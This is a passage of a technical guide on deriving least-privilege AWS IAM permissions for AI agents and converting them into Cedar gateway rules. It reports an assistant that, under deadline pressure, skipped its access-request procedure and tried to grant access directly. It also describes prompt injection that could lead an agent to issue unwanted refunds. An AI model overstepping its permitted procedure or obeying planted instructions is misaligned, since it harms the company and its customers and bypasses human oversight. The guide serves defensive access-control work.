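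For an action that can be limited to particular servers, the draft contains a resource placeholder such as `instance/${InstanceId}`, which the owner has to replace with real identifiers. Typing an asterisk is quicker, but it lets the agent stop any server in the account. Some actions can't be limited to particular resources, and IAM requires an asterisk for these.

### How many days of logs are enough

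*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured how far logs can narrow a policy and how often the narrowed policy blocks later requests. The tool takes an existing policy and a log, then narrows each statement as far as it can while still allowing every logged request. In the paper's example, teaching assistants may use any action that begins with `s3:Get` on a whole course folder. The log contains only downloads from the autumn term, so the tool changes the statement to `s3:GetObject` on the autumn folder. Unlike Access Analyzer, the tool works out the resources itself.

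They tried it on 11 roles from Amazon colleagues' accounts, with three months of logs for each. On average the tool removed 76% of the actions. To test for wrongly blocked requests, they narrowed each policy using only the first part of its log and then counted how many of the logged requests it still allowed:

- With the first 5% of the log, six of the 11 policies allowed everything.
- With the first 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of the requests.
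- With the first half, all 11 policies allowed everything.

The failures came from roles that created resources first and later moved data or deleted things. D'Antoni and colleagues conclude that policies generated from more than two months of logs generalise well. But every request in the test came from the same three months, so the experiment couldn't show whether a policy would block a yearly task that runs in another month. The maintenance agent's policy, for example, would have passed this test on logs from July to September and still failed in December.

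*Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) describes a tool that applies the same idea to Cedar, narrowing each `permit` in a policy to fit an access log. An organisation could try this on an agent policy that is already in use, but not on a new agent, which has no log.

### What the code requires

IAM Policy Autopilot drafts a policy from source code, before the application has run. AWS released it as an open-source tool on 30 November 2025 (AWS, 2025). People can run it from the command line, and coding assistants can call it through MCP. It first supported Python, TypeScript and Go, and in May 2026 AWS announced support for Java and Terraform-aware policy generation (AWS, 2026).

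Programs call AWS through a software development kit (SDK), a library with one function for each cloud operation. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon and built the tool, explain how it generates a policy from those calls.

The tool first searches the code for SDK calls and works out which service each belongs to. The operation name alone doesn't always identify the service, because 1,257 of the 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service, and `TagResource` belongs to 256. In Python, the tool resolves this by comparing the arguments. A call to `put_object` with a `Bucket` must be for S3, because the media storage service's `put_object` expects a `Path` instead.

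Next, it looks up the IAM actions for each operation in AWS's official reference. An action's name doesn't always match the operation's. In the launch talk, which Kazuya published as a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a coding assistant wrote a policy with the action `s3:HeadBucket`, which doesn't exist. The SDK's HeadBucket operation requires the IAM action `s3:ListBucket`. One operation can also need several actions. Copying a file, for example, requires permission to read and write.

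Some necessary permissions don't correspond to any call in the code. If a program uploads a file to an encrypted bucket, S3 requests an encryption key from AWS's key service on the program's behalf, and the program's role needs permission for that request too. Autopilot looks up each operation in a list of such dependencies, adds any it finds, and repeats the check on the added operations until it finds no more.

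Finally, it writes the policy and records the reason for each action, such as the file and line of the call, so a reviewer can trace every permission to its source. The same code gives the same policy unless AWS's reference data changes.

The draft deliberately allows more than the code needs. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot*, the drafts put a working application ahead of minimal permissions. For one S3 upload, the draft allows six actions on stored files, including changing a file's access list and its tags. It allows them on every file in every bucket, because the bucket's name comes from a setting that the tool can't read. A draft for the maintenance agent might therefore contain more than five operations, and it could apply to every server the retailer has.

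Since August 2026, Autopilot can also read plans from Terraform, a program that creates cloud infrastructure from configuration files. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), the resulting policies grant permissions to create and manage that infrastructure. An agent that only uses the infrastructure doesn't need these permissions, so they belong in the role that deploys it. When Akaike (2026) tried the feature on a plan for one bucket and one database table, the policy allowed 28 database actions, including deleting the table's records.

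### How well the generated IAM policies worked

Filieri and colleagues tested Autopilot on ten small applications, each in four programming languages. They deployed each application with a generated policy and checked whether it ran without permission errors. They also found a minimal policy for each by removing actions until the application broke.

They ran the same test on policies from Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and iamfast, an older program that also reads source code. For comparison, they calculated the tightest set of AWS managed policies that would cover each application's needs:

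| Source of the policy | Application ran | Actions allowed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 90% | 2.2 to 4.4 times, depending on the language |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt | about 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with irrelevant project files | 19% to 88%, depending on the prompt | about 1.4 times |
| iamfast | 10% | 0.8 times |
| AWS managed policies | not tested | 51 times |

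With a good prompt, the model did as well as Autopilot and allowed fewer unnecessary actions. The prompt that gave no advice about resources scored 25%, and telling the model to use a wildcard for any unknown resource name raised the score to 90%. Autopilot's advantage is that its result doesn't depend on chance or on how a prompt is worded.

Filieri and colleagues identify three common errors when language models write IAM policies:

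- They leave out a permission. One application needed an encryption key that its code never mentions, and the model almost always missed it.
- They make the policy too specific, for instance by guessing a resource name that turns out to be wrong.
- They invent content, such as the condition key `redshift-data:DbName`, which doesn't exist.

All three make the policy too narrow, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that models writing Cedar more often made policies too wide. At least part of the difference comes from the tests. An application with too many permissions still runs, so Filieri and colleagues' pass rates reflect only missing access. Models' training data also lacks any operations added after it was collected, and AWS added 1,760 in 2025.

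Autopilot's one failure had a similar cause to the model's missing encryption key. A database operation depended on a second operation that wasn't in Autopilot's list. AWS has since added it, but experts still compile the list by hand, so other entries may be missing.

The second test used a real chatbot with many parts, each with its own role. The researchers replaced the developers' policies on 12 of these roles, one at a time, and ran typical tasks. Autopilot's policies worked for 11. The twelfth part read a setting through a helper library instead of calling the SDK directly, so Autopilot missed the permission and 12 of 16 tasks failed. When told to use wildcards, the model also succeeded on 11 parts in all five attempts. On the twelfth, it included the permission Autopilot had missed but usually got the setting's name wrong.

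### Where the 97% figure comes from

In the launch talk that Kazuya transcribed, an AWS product manager said that AWS had compared Autopilot's policies with developers' live policies in internal data, and that Autopilot's contained 97% fewer permissions. He concluded that the live policies were 97% overprivileged.

That conclusion follows only if Autopilot's policies contained everything the applications needed, and he didn't say whether anyone had run the applications with those policies. He also didn't say how many policies AWS compared or how it chose them.

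A few wildcards could produce such a figure. Suppose nine roles have 20 permissions each, and a tenth has a wildcard that allows all of AWS's roughly 20,000 actions. If Autopilot gives each role ten permissions, the total falls from 20,180 to 100, a reduction of 99.5%, but nine of the ten roles lose only half their permissions.

The published paper supports a much smaller reduction. By its own counts, Autopilot's policies for the chatbot allow 586 actions in total and the developers' policies allow 937, so Autopilot's allow 37% fewer. The abstract says about 60% fewer, but it seems to have reversed the comparison, since the developers' policies allow 60% more actions than Autopilot's.

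Most of the difference comes from one part of the chatbot, for which the developers allowed 339 actions and Autopilot allowed 70. Without that part, the reduction is 14%. For two other parts, Autopilot allowed more than twice as many actions as the developers, because its analysis included shared code that those parts never ran. A policy generated from code can therefore be broader than one an experienced developer wrote.

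### An agent that chooses its calls at run time

In an ordinary program, the code determines which operations run and in what order, whereas in an agent the model determines this during the session. Static analysis can still list what the agent's tools can do if each tool has fixed SDK calls. For example, if the maintenance agent has one such tool for each of its five operations, no prompt can make those tools perform a sixth operation.

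The analysis doesn't determine when the agent should use a tool or which resources it should use it on. The code for stopping a server is the same whether the model chooses a test server or the one that takes customers' payments. An owner who wants to protect the payments server has to restrict access to it in the IAM policy or at the gateway.

Static analysis can't work out which permissions a general-purpose tool needs. If the retailer replaced the five tools with one called `run_aws`, which runs any operation named in its argument, the draft would contain no permissions for that tool. Filieri and colleagues say that Autopilot can't handle calls whose names the program fills in at run time. The draft would also omit permissions for scripts the agent writes itself, because they don't exist when the analysis runs. The owner would then be tempted to grant `ec2:*`. Keeping the five separate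 tools avoids the problem.

Logs of a general-purpose tool record only a sample of one model's choices. If a model that checks servers with `ec2:DescribeInstances` is replaced by one that uses `ec2:DescribeInstanceStatus`, a policy generated from the old logs would block the new call. The logs may also contain calls that nobody wanted. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which is risky for an agent that reads text from strangers.

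### When the three sets disagree

An owner who has all three sets can learn more by comparing them than by picking one. Each kind of disagreement has a few likely causes:

| Granted | Used | In the code | Likely cause | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | a leftover or an overly broad grant | leave it out |
| yes | no | yes | a rare task or abandoned code | find out when it runs |
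| yes | yes | no | a call the analysis missed, or someone else using the role | find the caller in CloudTrail |
| no | no | yes | a tool that has never worked, or a false match in the analysis | check the code before granting it |
| no | yes | either | a denied call, or a grant that someone has since removed | allow it only if somebody can justify it |

For the maintenance agent, the first row covers the three operations that the policy should omit, and the second covers `ec2:CopySnapshot`. The logs don't show whether that operation belongs in the policy, but the developer who wrote the year-end tool can say. Once the owner has removed any unwanted calls, the used set can be the minimum for the new policy. The granted set can be a provisional maximum, though it may be very broad.

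AWS recommends using Autopilot for the first policy, then Access Analyzer to find permissions that the role doesn't use. In October, Access Analyzer would flag `ec2:CopySnapshot`, and an owner who removed everything it flagged would be back to four operations. The owner would know to keep the permission if a note next to it gave the date of the next year-end copy.

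## Turning IAM permissions into rules for an agent's tools

Once the owner has chosen a set of IAM permissions, someone has to turn it into rules the gateway can apply. IAM allows or denies cloud operations such as `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, whereas the gateway allows or denies tool calls such as `issue_refund`. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to know which operations each tool call causes.

No product or paper appears to automate the whole conversion. AWS designed AgentCore's policy authoring to start from written documents. The inputs that Help Net Security lists for Greenlight don't include IAM permissions, and IAM Policy Autopilot writes IAM policies, not Cedar. The procedure below joins up what these tools can do and leaves the rest to the owner:

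| Step | Existing help |
|---|---|
| 1. List the tools and their arguments | AgentCore's schema |
| 2. Find the AWS operations that each tool performs | IAM Policy Autopilot |
| 3. Keep a tool only if IAM allows all its operations | IAM's policy simulator, for single operations |
| 4. Carry over IAM's resource limits and conditions | none |
| 5. Add limits on the arguments | AgentCore's policy authoring, if the limits are in a document |
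| 6. Write the Cedar rules | the compiler, which checks names and types |

The aim has an exact form. For a tool t called with arguments a, let R(t, a) be the set of AWS requests that the call causes. Each request includes its operation, its resource and any facts that IAM conditions test. Let E be the effective permissions of the identity that the owner uses as the source. Before step 5, the converted policy should permit these calls:

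{ (t, a) : R(t, a) ⊆ E }

In words, a call goes through only if IAM would allow every request it causes.

### A support agent with three tools

Suppose a retailer sells in Europe and the United States, and its order numbers begin with `EU-` or `US-`. An AI support agent acts for whichever employee is signed in. The owner starts from `support-eu`, the European support staff's IAM role, which covers only European orders.

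Steps 1 and 2 produce this list:

| Tool | Arguments | AWS operations |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | `order_id` | `dynamodb:GetItem` on the `Orders` table |
| `issue_refund` | `order_id`, `amount` | `dynamodb:UpdateItem` on the `Payments` table |
| `store_receipt` | `order_id`, `text` | `s3:PutObject` in the `shop-receipts` bucket and `kms:GenerateDataKey` on its encryption key |

DynamoDB is AWS's database service, and both tables use the order number as their key. S3 handles encryption for the tool. According to Tutorials Dojo, Autopilot doesn't generate bucket policies or key policies, so the owner has to check the encryption key's policy separately.

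In step 3, the owner finds that the role allows all four operations and keeps all three tools. If the role lacked permission to use the encryption key, every upload would fail, and the owner would drop `store_receipt` even though the role allows `s3:PutObject`. Requiring the role to allow every operation a tool needs matters more when one tool does several things. For example, a tool that paid a refund and then stored the receipt could pay the customer but fail to store the receipt.

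The requirement can also make the policy too narrow. If support staff never upload receipts themselves, their role may not include `s3:PutObject`, and the agent would lose a tool it needs. The owner would then have to justify that permission separately.

Step 4 deals with the role's limits, which restrict refunds to one table and to keys that begin with `EU-`. The tool's code always writes to `Payments`, so the rule needs no condition for the table, though it would if the table were an argument. The key is an argument, `order_id`, so its limit becomes a condition in Cedar. The same condition works for receipts only because the tool names each file after its order.

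Step 5 needs a source other than IAM. The retailer's written rules limit refunds to 500 euros, and the tool's amounts are in whole euros. AWS's reference pages label each operation with an access level, such as Write, which helps the owner find the tools that most need such limits.

### The IAM statement and the Cedar rule

This is the statement in `support-eu` that lets staff update payments:

```
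{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "dynamodb:UpdateItem",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:123456789012:table/Payments",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringLike": { "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": "EU-*" }
  }
}
```

And this is the Cedar rule for the refund tool:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Support___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/support-gateway"
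)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-eu" &&
  context.input.order_id like "EU-*" &&  // from IAM
  context.input.amount > 0 &&            // from the refund rules
  context.input.amount <= 500            // from the refund rules
};
```

Side by side, the two have these parts:

| Part | IAM statement | Cedar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | `Allow` | `permit` |
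| Who | whoever holds the role `support-eu` | users whose token has the role `support-eu` |
| Action | `dynamodb:UpdateItem` | `issue_refund` |
| Resource | the `Payments` table | the gateway |
| Which orders | keys that match `EU-*` | `order_id` matches `EU-*` |
| Amount | no limit | 1 to 500 euros |

The other two rules have the same caller, gateway and order condition, but no amount.

The names in the rules must match those used by the system that enforces them. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, can check Cedar rules inside the agent's own process. Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, found that Strands names actions in the form `Action::"search"`, without the `AgentCore::` prefix. Its Python version has no setting for adding a prefix, so rules written for the gateway would need new names. Strands checks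 action names only if the developer supplies the tool definitions. When Jinno supplied them and misspelled `search` as `serch`, the program failed to start. Without them, a permit rule with a misspelled action name would match no calls.

### Why the converted rule has no cap on refunds

Without step 5, the Cedar rule would have no condition on the amount, because IAM can't tell a refund of 40 euros from one of 40,000. DynamoDB does let an IAM condition test which fields an update touches, so IAM could restrict the tool to a field called `refund_amount`, but it can't test the value in that field. A conversion based on R(t, a) therefore treats both refunds alike:

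| Call | Rule from IAM alone | Rule with limits on the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 euros on EU-10482 | permit | permit |
| Refund 40,000 euros on EU-10482 | permit | deny |
| Refund −40 euros on EU-10482 | permit | deny |
| Refund 40 euros on US-20931 | deny | deny |

Whoever wrote the statement may have only wanted staff to be able to correct misspelled names in payment records, which requires `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. The conversion turns that permission into a right to issue refunds because the refund tool uses the same operation. It would also allow a `cancel_payment` tool for the same reason. The operations alone don't show whether people with the source role are meant to do what each tool does, so the owner has to decide.

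If an owner can't find a written limit for a tool that changes data, they should withhold the permit until someone supplies one. IAM doesn't provide a sensible default, because an IAM statement with no limit usually means only that IAM couldn't express one.

### IAM conditions that the gateway can't check

Information also goes missing in the other direction. IAM conditions can depend on facts that are absent from a tool call:

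| IAM condition | What it restricts | Counterpart at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| `dynamodb:LeadingKeys` | which records the caller can use | an argument, if the call includes the key |
| `aws:PrincipalTag/department` | which department the caller belongs to | a claim in the user's token, if the company adds one |
| `aws:CurrentTime` | when the permission applies | Dogwood's clock |
| `aws:SourceVpc` | which private network the request comes from | none in the tool schema |
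| `aws:ResourceTag/stage` | which resources, by their labels | none in the tool schema |

The role of the maintenance agent from the previous section might allow `ec2:StopInstances` only on servers tagged `stage=test`. The agent's tool takes a server ID, and the gateway can't look up the server's tags. If the converter drops the condition, the Cedar rule lets the agent stop any server, including the one that takes payments.

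This does no harm if the tool runs under a role with the same tag condition, because IAM still denies the request after the gateway allows the call. But if the owner converted an employee's permissions and the tool runs under a broader role, only the gateway could have enforced the limit. The owner could list the test servers' IDs in the rule and keep the list up to date, add the condition to the tool's role, or leave out the permit.

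Network conditions need particular care. IAM checks where the tool's request to AWS comes from, while the gateway receives the agent's request to the tool, which may come from a different network. Copying an address range from an IAM policy into a gateway rule could therefore block everything or let in the wrong callers.

Dropping a condition from an IAM statement that denies access makes the policy too narrow instead of too wide. For example, "deny updates from outside the office network" becomes "deny updates", which also blocks updates from inside the network. Dropping the whole statement makes the policy too wide. A converter that discards whatever it can't translate will therefore make both kinds of error.

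Even a condition with a counterpart can change meaning. Suppose IAM denies all requests from callers whose `department` tag is not equal to `support`. IAM counts a missing tag as "not equal", so it also denies a caller who has no department. Here are two Cedar versions:

```
// lets through a caller with no department
forbid(principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser, action, resource)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
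  principal.getTag("department") != "support"
};

// blocks that caller, as IAM does
forbid(principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser, action, resource)
unless {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "support"
};
```

The first version follows the wording of the IAM condition more closely, but it is the wrong one. Patterns are a less serious source of error. In IAM, `EU-????` matches exactly four characters after the hyphen. Cedar's `like` operator has only the asterisk wildcard, and `EU-*` matches any number of characters after the hyphen.

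### Wildcards and NotAction

A wildcard in the source role can grant far more access than the role's name suggests. AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy includes 3,061 actions, according to *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026) from IAMTrail, a tracker of changes to AWS's managed policies. Its wildcards include `ssm:Get*`, which covers stored passwords and other secrets if the encryption key's permissions allow it, and `lambda:Get*`, which covers the settings of Lambda functions, where developers often leave credentials. An owner who converted this role might permit a tool that reads secrets because the role is "read-only".

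The policy also keeps changing. IAMTrail has recorded 113 versions since 2019, more than one a month, most recently on 30 October 2026.

The safest way to convert an IAM wildcard is to check which operations on the agent's tool list it matches, then list the matching tools by name in Cedar. If the source role allows `dynamodb:*`, the support agent gets rules only for its own tools. When AWS adds a new DynamoDB operation, the role gains access to it, but the Cedar rules don't change.

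New operations can still get in later by three routes:

- A developer adds a `delete_order` tool and someone runs the conversion again. The old wildcard covers `dynamodb:DeleteItem`, so the new tool gets a permit that nobody considered.
- A developer changes what `read_order` does. The Cedar rule names only the tool, so it permits the new behaviour too.
- The agent has a general tool such as `run_aws`, and the converter writes `context.input.operation like "dynamodb:*"`. Every future DynamoDB operation then passes.

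Saving the list of tools and operations from the last conversion lets the owner spot the first two by comparing it with the new list. For the third, the rule should list operations by name.

In Cedar, leaving `action` unconstrained works as a wildcard. One of Jinno's test policies does this to let an administrator take any action. The policy is a natural translation of an IAM administrator role, and it also covers every tool connected later.

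`NotAction` matches every operation except the ones it lists. An `Allow` statement with `"NotAction": "iam:*"` therefore allows every operation outside IAM, including those of services AWS hasn't launched yet. Translating it literally as "permit every tool except those that change IAM" would also permit tools added later. The owner should instead test each tool's operations against the statement, as with a wildcard. In a `Deny` statement, `NotAction` blocks every operation that isn't listed, including new ones.

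### The right to pass a role

A service that receives a role through `iam:PassRole` works with that role's permissions, which may be wider than those of whoever passed it. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) lists as typical leftovers a Lambda role that can pass any role and a role that somebody widened after a deployment failed.

Suppose the retailer adds a tool called `run_report`, which takes a script and a role as arguments, creates a Lambda function from the script and assigns it the role. If `support-eu` may create functions and pass any role, step 3 keeps the tool, since IAM allows both operations. The agent could then write a script, assign the function an administrator's role and do things that neither the agent nor the support staff could do directly.

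The mistake is in R(t, a), which should include the requests made by any program the call starts. Those requests depend on the role the call passes. The tool's code should always pass the same role, or the Cedar rule should check that the `role` argument matches one approved name. The owner then has to count everything the approved role can do as part of the tool's operations.

### Whose permissions to convert

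The example started from the role of the support staff, but the retailer has other roles it could have used. Suppose Marta, a trainee in European support, may read orders but not issue refunds. The tools run under a shared role that serves both regions, and the retailer has also given the agent a role of its own for European orders. What the agent may do for Marta depends on which of them the owner converts:

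| Source | What the agent may do for Marta |
|---|---|
| Marta's own role | read European orders |
| The role that the tools run under | use all three tools on every order |
| The agent's own role | use all three tools on European orders |

Only the rules based on Marta's role keep her from issuing refunds through the agent. The other two sets of rules give her access through the agent that she doesn't have herself. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (2026) gives the example of a marketing company that gives an agent broad read access so that it can serve many roles. John, a new employee with limited permissions, asks it to analyse why customers leave, and it returns sensitive details about specific customers that he couldn't have opened himself. The logs attribute the activity to the agent, not to John.

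Shared tool roles can easily give users more access than they need. Teleport, which sells access controls, points out that a Lambda function behind AgentCore can identify AgentCore as its caller but not the person who made the request. Everyone therefore uses the tool with the same permissions, which have to be broad enough for the most senior user.

An agent's own role can be just as broad. AWS's policy for its FinOps Agent names 239 actions across 41 services, according to IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026). That agent may need all of them, but the list would be a poor starting point for a smaller agent. Default roles also need checking. The security firm Zenity found that AgentCore's default IAM role gave agents excessive permissions, which AWS fixed in September 2026, SC Media reported.

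Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions. Observer adds that he expects many jobs to need less. As a formula, the agent's permissions for a user are

E = E_user ∩ E_agent

where E_agent is whatever the agent needs for its job. The tools' role only has to be wide enough to carry out the permitted calls. For Marta, the intersection contains reading European orders. For a manager who can also change prices, it contains the three support tools and leaves out the prices.

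At the gateway, this means converting each staff role separately and tying the resulting rules to that role in the user's token, as the refund rule does with `support-eu`. Marta's token would have a different role, which permits only `read_order`. This approach doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight with nobody signed in, because there is no E_user, so the owner has to keep E_agent narrow from the start.

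### Why an employee's permissions can be too wide for an agent

Many employees have access they never use, or would use only after asking a colleague. An agent given the same permissions doesn't have these habits, which IAM doesn't record. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, argues that agents are lower-trust identities because they find routes nobody anticipated when granting permissions.

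Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes such a case from a company's own tests. An assistant's job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. No attacker was involved. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a permission that is harmless while people follow the usual procedure can let an agent bypass that procedure.

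Prompt injection can exploit the same access. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges for the wrong person. A support employee who reads "refund every order this customer has placed" in an email will probably ignore it. An agent with the employee's permissions might obey, and IAM would accept the request as a valid one from an authorised user.

The lack of a daily limit also matters more for an agent than for a person. An employee allowed to refund 500 euros at a time might issue 20 refunds on a busy day, so a company can tolerate having no limit, but an agent could issue thousands before anyone checked.

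Agents also tend to keep inherited permissions they no longer need. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes agents that take on their creator's permissions and still have them after that person changes jobs, and others that start as trials on a borrowed account and carry the same access into production. ITPro cites a survey of 800 British and American IT leaders in which only 21% had controls for governing such non-human identities. If the retailer converts a role to Cedar rules only once, those rules will still allow the excess access after someone removes it from the role.

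Some products let an administrator narrow a user's permissions just for agents. The data company Snowflake added a ceiling on permissions that applies whenever it detects an agent session. In an example from Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents*, agents can read data across the account, but they can write only to a test database and can't take on administrative roles. The ceiling can only remove permissions. In Cedar, a `forbid` policy does the same. For example, the retailer could let its staff refund 500 euros by hand but forbid the agent from refunding more than 100.

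The Biometric Update article goes further and suggests giving the agent authority for one action at a time. The user confirms a specific request, and the system records the agent, the user's account, the resource and the permitted action. The receiving system accepts a matching request once, and the authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. This would suit large refunds better than order lookups, which are too frequent for a user to confirm one by one.

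### Carrying the user's identity to the data

In August 2026 AWS published a design in which the services behind the agent check the user's permissions themselves. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes how it works for an agent that serves both sales and finance staff:

1. An employee signs in with a company account, and the sign-in service adds the employee's department to the token.
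2. AgentCore Runtime, the service that runs the agent, checks the token and can reject the request before it reaches the agent.
3. The agent passes the user's details along when it requests data.
4. Each service returns only what that user may see. DynamoDB can limit the records to the user's department, and Salesforce can apply its own sharing rules.

AWS calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". If someone plants an instruction for the agent to fetch finance records for a salesperson, DynamoDB denies the request. For the retailer, this would solve the problem of conditions the gateway can't check, because the database could keep the limits on which records a user can access, and the Cedar rule could focus on checking amounts.

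The protection varies by service. Bedrock Knowledge Bases, which stores documents for agents to search, relies on a filter in the application, and AWS recommends separate knowledge bases with their own IAM policies where the separation must be strict. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes a related feature that passes a user's identity between services, so that the receiving service uses that user's permissions. AWS (2024) stated that for services that don't take part, access still depends on the IAM role alone.

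The design also enforces only the upper limit in Garman's rule. A manipulated agent can't exceed the salesperson's permissions, but it can misuse any of them. DynamoDB can restrict Marta's agent to European orders, but it can't limit the amount of a refund.

### Separate identities for agents

AWS announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The service gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. The Swiss news site Inside IT contrasts this with agents that borrow an employee's permissions.

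*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes how the preview issues identities. AWS compares facts about the running program with a template and then issues a short-lived credential, which limits how long a thief could use a copy. The credential is either a signed token that lasts at most an hour or a certificate that lasts 12 hours by default. Administrators can shorten the certificate's lifetime to one hour. The preview covers AgentCore's runtime and gateway as well as AWS's service for running containers.

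Biometric Update reported that organisations can use the new identities in access policies. The retailer could therefore give its support agent and a reporting agent different permissions even if both run under one role. Until now, narrowing the role's permissions for one agent would have narrowed them for the other.

Giving an agent a new identity doesn't by itself narrow its access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent under a broad role can still do everything that role allows. Someone still has to write the narrower policy, and the conversion is no easier than before. An owner who replaces the user's identity with the agent's, instead of using both, would also bring back Marta's problem.

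In some cases, IAM can already give a person and their agent different access. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for agents that run on engineers' laptops. His sign-in program looks for traces that coding agents leave in their environment and adds the agent's name to the user's credentials. An IAM policy could then let an engineer open certain files but deny the same request from their agent. Steele warns that a malicious agent could hide those traces, and he presents the demonstration more as a way to improve record-keeping than as a way to block access. If a source role contains a condition that separates engineer from agent, the converter has to evaluate it as if the agent were making the request. Evaluating it as the engineer would give the agent access that the condition is meant to deny.

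AWS previewed IAM Credential Broker, for access to systems outside AWS, on 29 November 2026. An agent acting for a user has only that user's rights in the other system, according to @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. The user approves the access once, and the broker renews it in the background so the agent can finish its task without asking again. This is convenient for long jobs, but the approval covers later actions the user hasn't seen, so the gateway or the other system still has to limit individual actions.

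## Checking a generated policy by validation, proof and review

Suppose the retailer with the support agent wants supervisors to handle larger refunds. Its written rule is "Supervisors may refund up to 2,000 euros on any order", and a language model turns it into this permit:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Support___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/support-gateway"
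)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" &&
  context.input.amount <= 2000
};
```

The draft matches the sentence but allows negative amounts, so a supervisor's agent could refund −40 euros. Checks that use no information about the retailer's intentions will miss this error. Finding it requires either a formal statement of what the retailer wants or a person who reads the rule and thinks of negative numbers.

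### Whether the names exist

Schema validation is the weakest of the three checks. The supervisor rule passes it because the refund tool exists, `amount` is one of the tool's arguments, and Cedar can compare a whole number with 2,000.

AWS's *Policy create and update* gives an example of a policy that fails, a permit for a tool called `nonExistentTool`. AgentCore accepts the request and sets the policy's status to `CREATING`. The owner has to check the status again to see `CREATE_FAILED` and the reason, that no gateway associated with the engine has such an action. A deployment script should therefore wait for the final status. Otherwise, if the failed policy was a `forbid`, the owner may rely on a limit that isn't there.

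The wording of that error also suggests that, if an engine serves several gateways, a tool name that exists on only one of them may pass validation even if the owner meant a tool on another gateway.

### Rules that always or never apply

AgentCore also runs Cedar Analysis, AWS's open-source toolkit for checking Cedar policies mathematically. AWS's *list_policy_generation_assets* lists seven findings that can accompany a generated policy:

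| Finding | Meaning | Example that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| `VALID` | the policy is ready to use | the supervisor rule |
| `INVALID` | the policy fails validation | a permit for `nonExistentTool` |
| `NOT_TRANSLATABLE` | the text can't become a policy | "Act in the customer's best interest" |
| `ALLOW_ALL` | a permit always applies | orders of at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 |
| `ALLOW_NONE` | a permit never applies | customers whose tier is both gold and platinum |
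| `DENY_ALL` | a prohibition always applies | a `forbid` with no conditions |
| `DENY_NONE` | a prohibition never applies | refunds both above 1,000 euros and below 500 |

AWS gives the gold-and-platinum permit as an example of writing "and" instead of "or", a mistake that both people and models make. This mistake is easy to spot in a table but much harder to spot in a permit with a dozen conditions.

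When an owner adds a policy to an engine, the analysis also covers the policies already there. It can therefore find a `permit` that an existing `forbid` cancels out, which checking the new policy alone would miss. By default (`FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`), AgentCore rejects the new policy if the analysis produces any finding. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the alternative setting, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. According to the developer guide, only the schema checks run, but according to *CreatePolicy*, the analysis still runs but doesn't stop the policy.

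AgentCore has no setting to ignore a single finding and act on the rest, which may cause trouble for rules that are broad on purpose. For example, the retail bank needs a permit that lets every caller use `verify_identity`, but the analysis looks for permits that allow every request for a tool. An unconditional `forbid` that switches off a faulty tool might also produce a finding. If AgentCore rejects such a rule, the owner can ignore all findings for that policy and keep the default for the others.

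These findings identify only extremes, such as a rule that allows every refund or none. The supervisor rule allows some refunds and denies others, so it passes. A version with a limit of 20,000 euros would also pass.

### Comparing two policies

An owner can find less extreme errors by comparing the draft with another policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes four possible results: the new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other denies. The comparison covers every possible request.

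Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, explains how the analysis works and proves that it is correct. It has five steps:

1. A symbolic compiler replaces the values in a request with unknowns and translates each rule into a formula about them.
2. A symbolic authoriser joins the formulas for each policy. The result is true when at least one `permit` is true and no `forbid` is. A rule that causes an error doesn't count as true, which matches the way Cedar skips such rules.
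3. Another component adds facts about groups, for instance that no group contains itself.
4. A solver looks for values that make the combined formula true. If none exist, the solver has proved that the difference in question can't occur.
5. If the solver finds such values, an extractor turns them into a counterexample, a specific request with the data needed to reproduce the decision.

For the retailer, the unknowns are the caller's role r, the order number o and the amount a. The old policy O has only the rule for European support staff, and the new policy N adds the supervisor rule:

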